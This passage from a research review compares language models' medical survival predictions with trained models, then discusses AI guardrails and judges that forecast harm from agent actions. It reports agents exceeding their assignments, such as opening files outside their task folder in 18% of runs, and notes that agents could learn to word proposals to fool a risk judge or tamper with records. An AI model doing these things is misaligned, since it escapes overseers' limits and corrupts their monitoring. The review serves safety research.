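The prompt's 10-year limit also distorts the comparison. Survprompt's estimate is the area under a curve that ends at year 10, so it can't exceed 10 years. The forests cover the whole follow-up period, which is 20 years in Providence. If a patient's imputed death falls at year 20, Survprompt is wrong by at least 10 years even if its curve is perfect. The limit can also help Survprompt, because its estimate for a patient who dies after 2 years can be at most 8 years too long, while a forest's error can be larger. It isn't clear how much of the colorectal or prostate result comes from the limit. Cutting off all the predictions and dates of death at 10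 years would have made the comparison fairer.

The forests may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers entered a zero wherever a value was missing. In the Providence data, a blood test that nobody ran therefore looked like a result of zero. The written descriptions given to the language model left out any test that hadn't been run.

### Close on average, weaker at ranking

The forest had the higher c-index in all ten groups. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, Survprompt had the smaller error in years but a c-index of only 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. This is possible because a forecaster who knows roughly how long prostate cancer patients live can predict most of their survival times closely and still put the patients in the wrong order.

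An experiment on lung cancer patients supports this explanation. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues gave both methods only one type of information at a time and measured the c-index:

| Information provided | Survprompt, MSK-CHORD | Forest, MSK-CHORD | Survprompt, Providence | Forest, Providence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| State of the disease, such as stage | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
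| Where the cancer has spread | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Age, sex and other demographics | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Earlier treatment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 or 0.51 | 0.50 or 0.51 |
| Pathology results | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Earlier treatment alone ranked the Providence patients no better than guessing, with a c-index of 0.51 for Survprompt and 0.50 for the forest. In MSK-CHORD, the two methods tied when given only the state of the disease. Adding everything else raised the forest's c-index by 0.06 but Survprompt's by only 0.02, which suggests that the language model makes less use of the finer details. In Providence the gains were closer, at 0.11 and 0.09.

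When Survprompt was given only the sites where the cancer had spread, it could hardly rank the Providence patients, but its average error rose only from 4.70 to 5.74 years. Much of its accuracy in years must therefore come from information about how long lung cancer patients live on average.

*Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which models had to predict whether each patient would outlive the mean survival time for that patient's type of cancer. Knowing the mean doesn't help with this task. Most models struggled even with eight worked examples in the prompt, and the task was the hardest of the three in the study.

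Zambrano Chaves and colleagues suggest training language models to rank patients, which is what Wei and colleagues did using censored records.

### The shape and calibration of the curves

Survprompt's average curves stayed close to the observed ones for about three years in MSK-CHORD and five years in Providence. After that, they usually fell too fast, so the model overestimated the risk of death. This may be because published long-term survival rates describe people who began treatment before newer drugs were available. The observed curves are also less certain at long horizons, particularly in MSK-CHORD, where the average recorded time was 1.7 to 3.2 years, depending on the cancer.

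The paper's results section and its table of D-calibration tests show that Survprompt failed in all ten groups, with a p-value of 0.01 for breast cancer in MSK-CHORD and below 0.001 for the other nine. But the discussion section describes Survprompt as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The table is the better guide because it gives the test results. The two sections also conflict on breast cancer in Providence, where the discussion reports a smaller error for Survprompt than for the forest, while the results section reports that the forest did better.

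A curve can fail this test while being only slightly off. With 9,280 breast cancer patients in the Providence test, even small deviations would show up, and the forests also failed in four of the five Providence groups. But the forests passed in all five MSK-CHORD groups, on the same patients for whom Survprompt failed.

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol returned a correctly formatted answer to every query, but they don't report how many of its curves rose at some point. A correctly formatted list of 21 probabilities can still break the rule that a survival curve never rises.

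Its answers varied little across three runs of the MSK-CHORD test. The standard deviation of each patient's predicted survival averaged 0.23 years, or about 12 weeks. This is small next to errors of two years or more, so averaging repeated answers would do little to improve them. Yes-or-no answers from older models varied more. *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy* (2025) tested versions of GPT-4 on stroke patients who had part of the skull removed. When asked three times whether each patient would survive to discharge, the models gave inconsistent answers for 18 to 30% of patients.

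### Early tests with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The first large tests mainly measured how well models ranked people by risk. *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on data from 47,468 people in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. The AUROC is the chance that a person who had a cardiovascular event got a higher risk estimate than a person who didn't. It was 0.725 for GPT-4 and 0.728 for the Framingham score, a formula doctors have long used to predict cardiovascular risk.

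But GPT-4's percentages were much too high:

| GPT-4's risk category | Median risk GPT-4 gave | Share who had an event within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Moderate | 15.6% | 4.9% |
| High | 27.3% | 11.2% |
| Everyone | 18.0% | 6.6% |

Some of the gap may be because the prompt asked about cardiovascular disease, while the study counted only major events. The Framingham score also overestimated risk, with a median of 11.4%. Still, GPT-4 put 45% of the participants in the high-risk category, defined as a risk above 20%.

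*Predicting Lung Cancer Patient Prognosis with Large Language Models* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 about survival after lung cancer surgery, with a separate question for each horizon from one to five years. GPT-4o mini averaged an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.706 for GPT-3.5 and 0.714 for logistic regression models trained on the hospital's own patients.

For each horizon, Hu and colleagues left out every patient whose follow-up ended before that date with no recorded death. At five years, only 669 of the 1,277 patients remained, and 43% of those had died. The study's yearly counts imply a five-year risk of about 29% if each lost patient is counted as alive until contact ended. This is the same mistake as dropping the 60 lost companies from the log of backup changes. A model that gave the correct average risk would have looked far too optimistic on the remaining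 patients. The problem didn't show because the study reported only measures of ranking.

### Too many predicted deaths

Newer tests have found even larger errors in the average predicted risk. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that gives token probabilities without writing any text. One task was to estimate, 24 hours after admission, a patient's chance of dying in hospital. The model's average estimate was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died.

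MedJev's ranking was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.926. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, scored 0.902 after training on hospital records, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison gave MedJev an advantage, because Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost on at most 1,000 of the roughly 265,000 available cases.

A two-parameter correction fitted to known outcomes cut MedJev's calibration error from 0.286 to 0.007 without changing the ranking. Fitting it to 50 known outcomes cut the error to about 0.03, but an average error of 3 percentage points is larger than the death rate. At this death rate, 50 cases include about one death, so the correction can do little more than lower all the estimates.

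A calibration correction fitted to one task may not work on another. When Lee and colleagues fitted a correction to medical exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnosis questions, the calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.112. MedJev's confidence in its exam answers was already well calibrated, but this did not predict how it would do on real patients.

A low calibration error isn't enough either, because it doesn't measure how well a model identifies which patients are in danger. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, had an error of only 0.02 for deaths in hospital, far lower than MedJev's before correction, but its AUROC was much worse, at 0.711.

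### Showing the model similar patients

Including similar patients and their outcomes in the prompt might improve the estimates. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* tested this on patients with 11 types of cancer. The model, Qwen3-8B, read each patient's discharge summary and answered whether the patient was likely to die within 90 days. The researchers counted a death as predicted if the model gave a yes answer a probability of at least 50%. In the test group, 16% of the patients died.

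| Prompt | Patients predicted to die | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's summary, original wording | 69% | 0.828 |
| Patient's summary, revised wording | 36% | 0.858 |
| Revised wording plus five random patients | 18% | 0.809 |
| Revised wording plus five similar patients | 18% | 0.818 |

Rewording the question nearly halved the number of predicted deaths. Adding examples brought the prediction close to the actual number of deaths but made the ranking of patients worse, and using similar patients as examples was hardly better than using random ones. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also ranked patients better without examples.

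The examples improved the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.144, but giving every patient a 16% risk would have scored slightly better, at just under 0.14.

The model seems to have partly copied the outcomes it saw. The more of the five example patients had died, the more likely it was to predict death, even when the researchers had picked the examples at random. When the examples were similar patients, the number of deaths among them influenced the answer almost as much as the model's reading of the patient's summary. The summary was the better source, giving the model an AUROC of 0.86 on its own, compared with 0.72 from counting deaths among the similar patients.

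If a prompt about the backups includes five past cases and three of them ended in data loss, the model may give a high risk whatever the details of the new change. This is another reason to give the model an overall rate from the log instead of past cases.

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers about patients in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage were similarly sensitive to the prompt, and warns against treating the models' numbers as direct estimates of risk.

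### Ranking against trained models

How a language model compares with a trained model depends on the outcome being predicted. *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, by Markus and Seinen, uses records from Dutch family doctors to compare Qwen3-30B with LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops uninformative variables. The table gives the AUROCs from this study and from Lee and colleagues.

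| Outcome | Language model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia within 5 years | 0.742 | 0.841 (LASSO) |
| Heart failure or stroke within 5 years, in people with diabetes | 0.684 | 0.779 (LASSO) |
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 (XGBoost) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 (XGBoost) |
| Hospital stay of more than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.719 (XGBoost) |
| Admission from the emergency department, judged on arrival | 0.745 | 0.809 (XGBoost) |

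The language model was best at predicting death in hospital, which depends mostly on how ill the patient is. Admission from the emergency department also depends on local practice, such as how readily a hospital admits people, and a model can learn that only from the hospital's records.

In the Dutch test, the prompt listed only the patient's age, sex and whichever of 47 conditions and drugs appeared in the past year's records. It also called for whole percentages, which are coarse when only 2.3% of the patients developed dementia. Markus and Seinen found that the language model often repeated the same few values and that its calibration was substantially worse than LASSO's.

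*ClinicRealm* (2026) reports the same general pattern for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on hospital records. Without training on the task, they usually did worse than models trained on the full dataset, but the best language models were competitive with models trained on only ten cases.

These studies suggest that a language model's ranking of patients by risk carries over to new groups better than its average risk does. Signs of severe illness mean much the same in most hospitals, but the share of patients who die depends on who gets admitted. Survprompt's averages were probably better because it used a stronger model, asked the model to state probabilities, and dealt with cancers whose survival rates are widely published. GPT-4's cardiovascular estimates show that asking for probabilities isn't enough to get accurate averages.

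### Predicting when something will happen

A survival curve also needs the right timing, which few of these studies test directly. Noroozizadeh, Kumar and Weiss (2025) came closest in *Forecasting Clinical Risk from Textual Time Series*. They turned published case reports about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into timelines. At various points in each timeline, they gave a model the next eight events and asked it to predict which would happen within an hour, a day or a week. All eight eventually happened, so the task tested only the model's predictions of timing.

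The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a model identifies most of the events that happen within the prediction horizon and raises few false alarms. At the one-day horizon, the best prompted model scored 0.460, while the best model trained on the task scored 0.653. On the same timelines, the best prompted score was 0.064 at one hour and 0.729 at one week. Part of this rise is expected because more events fall within a longer horizon. The prompted models were Llama 3.3 and OLMo, which are well behind the best models of 2026. The paper also includes survival predictions with a c-index of around 0.6, but those came from models with an extra trained component.

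*Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports a similar result. GPT-4 Turbo predicted deaths acceptably from medical notes, but its estimates of how long patients would stay in intensive care were off by 1.1 days on average, no better than a simple baseline that ignored the notes.

### How far memory could explain the results

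If a model had memorised the patients in a test, its results wouldn't show how well it predicts survival for new patients. MSK-CHORD is public, so it may have been in GPT-5.6-Sol's training data, and the one group in which Survprompt clearly had a smaller error than the forest comes from that dataset. But the other results don't fit memorisation. For lung cancer, Survprompt's c-index was 0.04 below the forest's in both datasets. Its integrated Brier score was much worse than the forests' in MSK-CHORD and close to theirs in Providence, although memorisation should have helped it more in MSK-CHORD.

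MedJev's results warrant more caution because Lee and colleagues adapted the model using notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital, and then tested it on patients from the same database. The notes include discharge summaries, so they may include the outcomes of some test patients' stays, which makes it questionable to call the test "zero-shot". However, the Qwen model that MedJev was built from had an AUROC of 0.899 for deaths in hospital without this adaptation, so most of the ability to rank patients by risk was already there.

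The sepsis reports come from PubMed, a database of medical papers that many language models were probably trained on. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore included RedPajama, whose training data excluded PubMed, and it scored within the range of the other models. All the models in that comparison had an extra trained component, so the result doesn't rule out memorization by prompted models. But if the prompted models had memorized the reports, it didn't help them much.

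Memory of published statistics and formulas more likely explains much of the success. GPT-4's cardiovascular estimates correlated at 0.89 with the Framingham score, and removing cholesterol and other blood fat results from the prompt only lowered its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.722. GPT-4 may have learned roughly what such formulas give for a person of a certain age, sex and blood pressure. This knowledge is legitimate and would help with a new patient.

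Asking the model where its number came from is unreliable. In *Outcome Prediction Using Multi-Modal Information* (2024), GPT-4 predicted five-year survival for 163 patients and cited sources. Of those sources, 17% or 32% were hallucinated, depending on how much of the patient's report the model saw.

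## What is known about judging the actions of AI agents

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. They want to use it as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. Rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the guardrail would count an action as a violation if it breaks the rule under any plausible reading. If a rule forbids destroying data the company needs, for example, the guardrail would have to allow for the possibility that an old customer list counts as needed.

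The full system is a long-term plan. The short-term proposal is to adapt existing language models and train them to briefly explain their risk estimates, which is close to the zero-shot judge for the backups. The threshold should be stricter when the estimate is uncertain.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

An average over several theories of what might go wrong can hide a dangerous one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore looked for upper bounds on the true risk. Their method can be tried on three invented theories about the backup change, each with a probability based on the company's records so far:

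| Theory | Probability | Loss within 30 days | Loss within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff catch nearly all faults within days | 70% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Some faults stay hidden for weeks | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| Some needed files exist only in the old backups | 5% | 50% | 60% |

The weighted average is 2.8% at 30 days and 8.7% at one year. If the third theory is true, the 30-day average is far too low.

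The first bound uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. For 30 days that is the third theory (5% × 50%), so the bound is that theory's 50%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this number is at least as high as the true risk, though they don't say how many are enough. The proof requires independent observations from one unchanging source. An agent's observations don't meet this requirement, because its actions affect what it sees next.

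The second bound drops this requirement. It uses only the theories whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. The bound is the highest risk that any of these theories predicts. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded because its probability of 5% is less than a tenth of the 100% total, so the 30-day bound is 1%. With α = 0.04, the third theory is included and the bound is 50%.

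The chance that the second bound always holds is at least 1 − α/p, where p is the true theory's prior probability. If all three theories started equally likely, that chance is at least 70% for α = 0.1 and at least 88% for α = 0.04.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and started with a probability above zero. The list may be infinite, as long as one can number the theories. Both results also assume that the system can calculate the probabilities correctly, and the paper describes doing this efficiently as an open problem. A language model that writes "2%" hasn't done this calculation, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

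Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depends on ten hidden zeros and ones, which makes 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, and otherwise the game lasts up to 25 pulls. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few pulls, and explosions were frequent. With α between these extremes, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average.

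With 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below about 0.001 for the formula to guarantee anything, and below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee. With larger values, the bound was usually too low for pulls with a true 50% chance of an explosion, where failure mattered most.

### Neither proposal gives harm a date

The Scientist AI guardrail estimates whether an action will lead to harm, without setting a date by which the harm must occur. In the slot-machine experiment, harm means an explosion on the next pull.

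Limiting the risk of each action can still allow a large total risk over many actions. One guardrail in the experiment used the true probabilities, but explosions were common when it allowed any pull with a risk of up to 10%. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 pulls at 10% each would give a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk over 25 pulls to 10% would require a threshold of about 0.42% per pull. In their 2026 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among an AI's outputs over a limited period, which is close to setting a horizon.

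One could add dates by defining a separate event for each horizon, such as a loss within 30 days and a loss within a year. The second bound then gives a curve that never falls, because it keeps the same theories at every horizon and each theory's curve never falls. The first bound can fall, as in the backup example, where it is 50% for 30 days but 20% for a year because the second theory has the largest product at one year (25% × 20%). Using the first bound for several dates would therefore require the monotonicity checks described earlier.

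### Forecasting an agent's next steps

Zhao and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence on language models. They cut records of simulated agent runs partway through and showed a model the history up to that point and the agent's next action. The model had to judge whether that action, or a specific later one, would break a safety rule. They tested seven models, looking up to six steps ahead in digital workflows and up to three in household tasks.

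Recall, the share of risky actions that a model catches, often fell after the first step, while overall accuracy held up. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a model that calls all of them safe is 90% accurate and catches none. But recall stayed fairly steady for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when it judged later steps directly, and some of the household results recovered at later steps. Making the models work through the intermediate steps before judging didn't consistently help.

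Part of the drop may have causes other than difficulty foreseeing consequences. The prompt includes the action for the first step, but the model has to guess what the agent will do in later steps. With the backups, the action is known and the model has to predict what follows from it. The results for different steps also come from different sets of runs, because a run that ends after three steps has no sixth step to score.

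These step-by-step labels don't give a cumulative risk. Suppose the risk of a violation is 2% at each of six steps. The chance of at least one violation by step six could be as low as 2%, if the same runs have violations at every step, or as high as 12%, if no run has more than one. Finding the actual figure requires data on whole runs.

Steps also don't measure calendar time. Six steps may take a minute or a week, and the record stops when the task ends. Shortening the retention period would take one step, but the company might not lose any data until months after the agent's last step. The models also answered yes or no, so the test can't show whether they would have given sensible probabilities.

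Zhao and colleagues then let the predictions block actions. In the digital workflows, this raised the safety scores of all four agents tested by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. They also reversed the predictions for one agent, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe. Compared with the normal predictions, this raised the agent's safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 but cut its task completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a better safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail's forecasts are accurate.

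Training can improve foresight, at least within a run. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on simulated runs to summarise what would probably happen next and then label the run as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. In one of their examples, an agent plans to update a graphics driver for a new project, which would break software it had set up for an earlier one. With the guard, attacks and other unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7.2% of cases on average across three benchmarks, compared with 14.9% when the researchers left out the forecasting part of the training. The rate was 5.2% with a guard that received a summary of what really happened next. When the guard was given only the first quarter of each run, the rate was 28%, so early warning remained difficult. The guard does not give probabilities or dates.

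### The nearest thing to a harm curve

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, calculated the probability that an agent would commit a violation within 1 to 10 steps. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated office and technical tasks. After each step, they placed the run on a five-level scale from "safe" to "violated", based on how sensitive the data was, how powerful the agent's tools were, and whether anyone could undo its actions. They then counted how often runs moved from each level to each other level and turned the counts into a table of probabilities. If the next level depends only on the current one, multiplying this table by itself gives the risk after two steps, three steps and so on.

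The risk varied widely by task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the risk was below 5% for agents at every level.

The model also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody intervenes. This follows from the model's structure, in which an agent always has some chance of moving up and can never come back from a violation. Only 4% of the system administration runs ended in a violation, and no run lasted more than 25 steps. Extending the curve far beyond 25 steps is as risky as extending a Weibull curve beyond its last horizon.

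Dhodapkar and Pishori compared their fitted model with a language model judge, Claude Haiku, on 72 test runs. Haiku, which was shown the runs one step at a time, caught 53% of those with a violation and raised false alarms on 38% of the others. The fitted model caught 95%, with false alarms on 12%. The comparison was uneven, though. Haiku had to say whether the current action was a violation, not whether one was coming. The fitted model also tracked risk with essentially the same rules that the researchers had used to label violations. Those rules are based on the type of tool and data, so they treat an email the same way whether or not the agent removed the personal details before sending it.

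Other researchers have fitted similar models to different events. *ProbGuard* (2025) predicts safety violations by embodied agents and self-driving cars. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits Kaplan–Meier curves to the step at which an agent gives up waiting and claims a reward, with censoring at step 20. The curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* are for failure at a task, with time measured by how long the task would take a person.

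All of these curves come from records of earlier runs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that the statistical methods for studying agents this way already exist, and that the obstacle is that evaluations seldom record the necessary data. No published study seems to have asked a language model for the probability that an AI agent's action will have caused harm by each of several dates.

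### Whether the medical results carry over

Language models' harm curves haven't been tested directly, so the main argument for trusting them is that language models have predicted cancer survival fairly well. Medicine helped a lot with those predictions, and less help of that kind is available for judging AI agents' actions.

A good starting point for predicting the survival of a patient with advanced lung cancer is the survival of other patients with the disease. It is less obvious which group to use for an AI agent's action. The backup change could be grouped with all changes to retention periods, with cost-cutting measures by AI agents, or with changes at companies that rarely test their backups. The choice of group can reverse a comparison of risks. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their tasks, runs at the "mild" level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared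 with 30% at the "critical" level, two steps up the scale. The mild runs came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were almost certain. Within each type of task, higher levels carried more risk.

Medical journals publish how many patients in each group survive, but for AI agents there are mostly incident reports. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, point out that incident rates can't be calculated from such reports, because nobody knows how many agents could have had an incident. They propose following groups of agents as epidemiologists follow groups of people, with time measured in completed tasks. In a first study, 200 agents, built on nine models, each did the same 18 tasks. In 18% of the 3,600 runs, the agent went beyond its assignment, for example by opening files outside its task folder.

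That is a base rate, but Jiang and Colditz caution that it doesn't describe agents in real use, which have other tasks and tools. Until there are base rates for those agents, the overall level of a judge's estimates is especially doubtful. Language models have overestimated death rates severalfold even in hospitals.

The environment is also less stable. Cancer treatment changes over years, while companies may replace the model behind an agent within months. Agents can also change as they work. In the study, they opened unnecessary files inside their folder in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve, but they went outside the folder at nearly the same rate throughout. More seriously, an agent can adapt to the judge, which a tumour cannot do. An agent that writes its own proposals may learn which descriptions get a low risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved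 problem for their guardrail.

Death is also an unusually clear event. With agents, the events that are easiest to verify are often not harms. Anyone can check a log for whether an agent opened a file outside its folder, but opening it may have done no damage. Deciding whether a loss of data was serious takes judgment. The Scientist AI's method of counting every plausible reading can only make the estimate more cautious. It doesn't provide a way to score the estimate afterwards.

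Finally, hospitals record deaths, whereas an agent's log records what the agent did, and the consequences may appear months later in another department's files. *SafePred* (2026) notes that existing safety benchmarks focus on immediate violations and leave out delayed or cumulative harms. Blocked actions never produce an outcome. An agent might also interfere with the records. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a theory of when harm *happens* and a theory of when harm *gets recorded* fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so past data can't show which one a system has learned.

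The backup change does better than most agent actions on these points, because people have made similar changes before, a loss can be defined in a few sentences, and a support team can record one. The medical results therefore give some support for a rough estimate, especially for ranking such changes by risk, but almost none for an action without a human precedent.

### Blocking, delaying or monitoring

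The guardrails above compare one probability with one threshold. In the first section, the old-copy company and the slow-fault company both had a one-year risk of 6%, so a threshold of 5% would block the change at both. But their survival curves have different shapes, which can justify a different decision at each company.

Suppose the 6% is the risk that the change adds, compared with leaving the backups alone. A permanent loss would cost $1 million, and the change saves $40,000 a year. The expected loss is $60,000, so the change as proposed isn't worth making at either company. There are two other options:

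- **Delay.** Staff spend two weeks copying needed files out of the old backups before the change. This costs $6,500 in work and lost savings, and removes the 5% first-day risk at the old-copy company.
- **Monitoring.** The change goes ahead at once, with daily checks that cost $10,000 a year and catch 80% of slow faults while a good copy still exists.

The table shows the expected gain over the first year:

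| Decision | Old-copy company | Slow-fault company |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as proposed | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Delay | **+$23,500** | −$26,500 |
| Approve with monitoring | −$22,000 | **+$18,000** |
| Block | $0 | $0 |

Delaying a change helps when the risk is on the first night, and monitoring helps when the risk comes later. But if the index to the old backups is missing and nobody can tell which files matter, delay doesn't help, and the company with the old copies should block the change.

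Whether the company can undo the action matters as much as the timing. Anyone can restore the 90-day setting in a minute, but that doesn't bring back deleted copies. If the slow-fault company restores it on day 30, its oldest copy will be only a week old, and a full 90-day history will take another 83 days. A slow fault could still destroy data during that time, so planning to reverse the change at the first sign of trouble gives less protection than it seems to.

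The agent could instead move the old copies to a locked archive and delete them later, which would make the first night's clean-up reversible. The archive has to last longer than people take to notice a missing file. If an accountant first looks for a table on day 75, a 30-day archive will already have been deleted. To decide how long to keep the archive, the company needs a second curve that shows how likely someone is to have discovered a loss by each date.

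Monitoring isn't always the right choice when an action's harm would come late. If an agent published customer records, criminals might not misuse them for months. Monitoring could reveal the misuse, but nobody could take the records back, so the company has to decide whether to allow publication beforehand.

In the backup example, misjudging the timing costs the company more than misjudging the total risk. If the slow-fault company's true one-year risk were 12% instead of 6%, monitoring would still be the better choice by $6,000. But if the judge wrongly put most of the 6% on the first day, the company would choose delay and lose $26,500 on average. Even in medicine, few studies have tested whether language models get the timing right.
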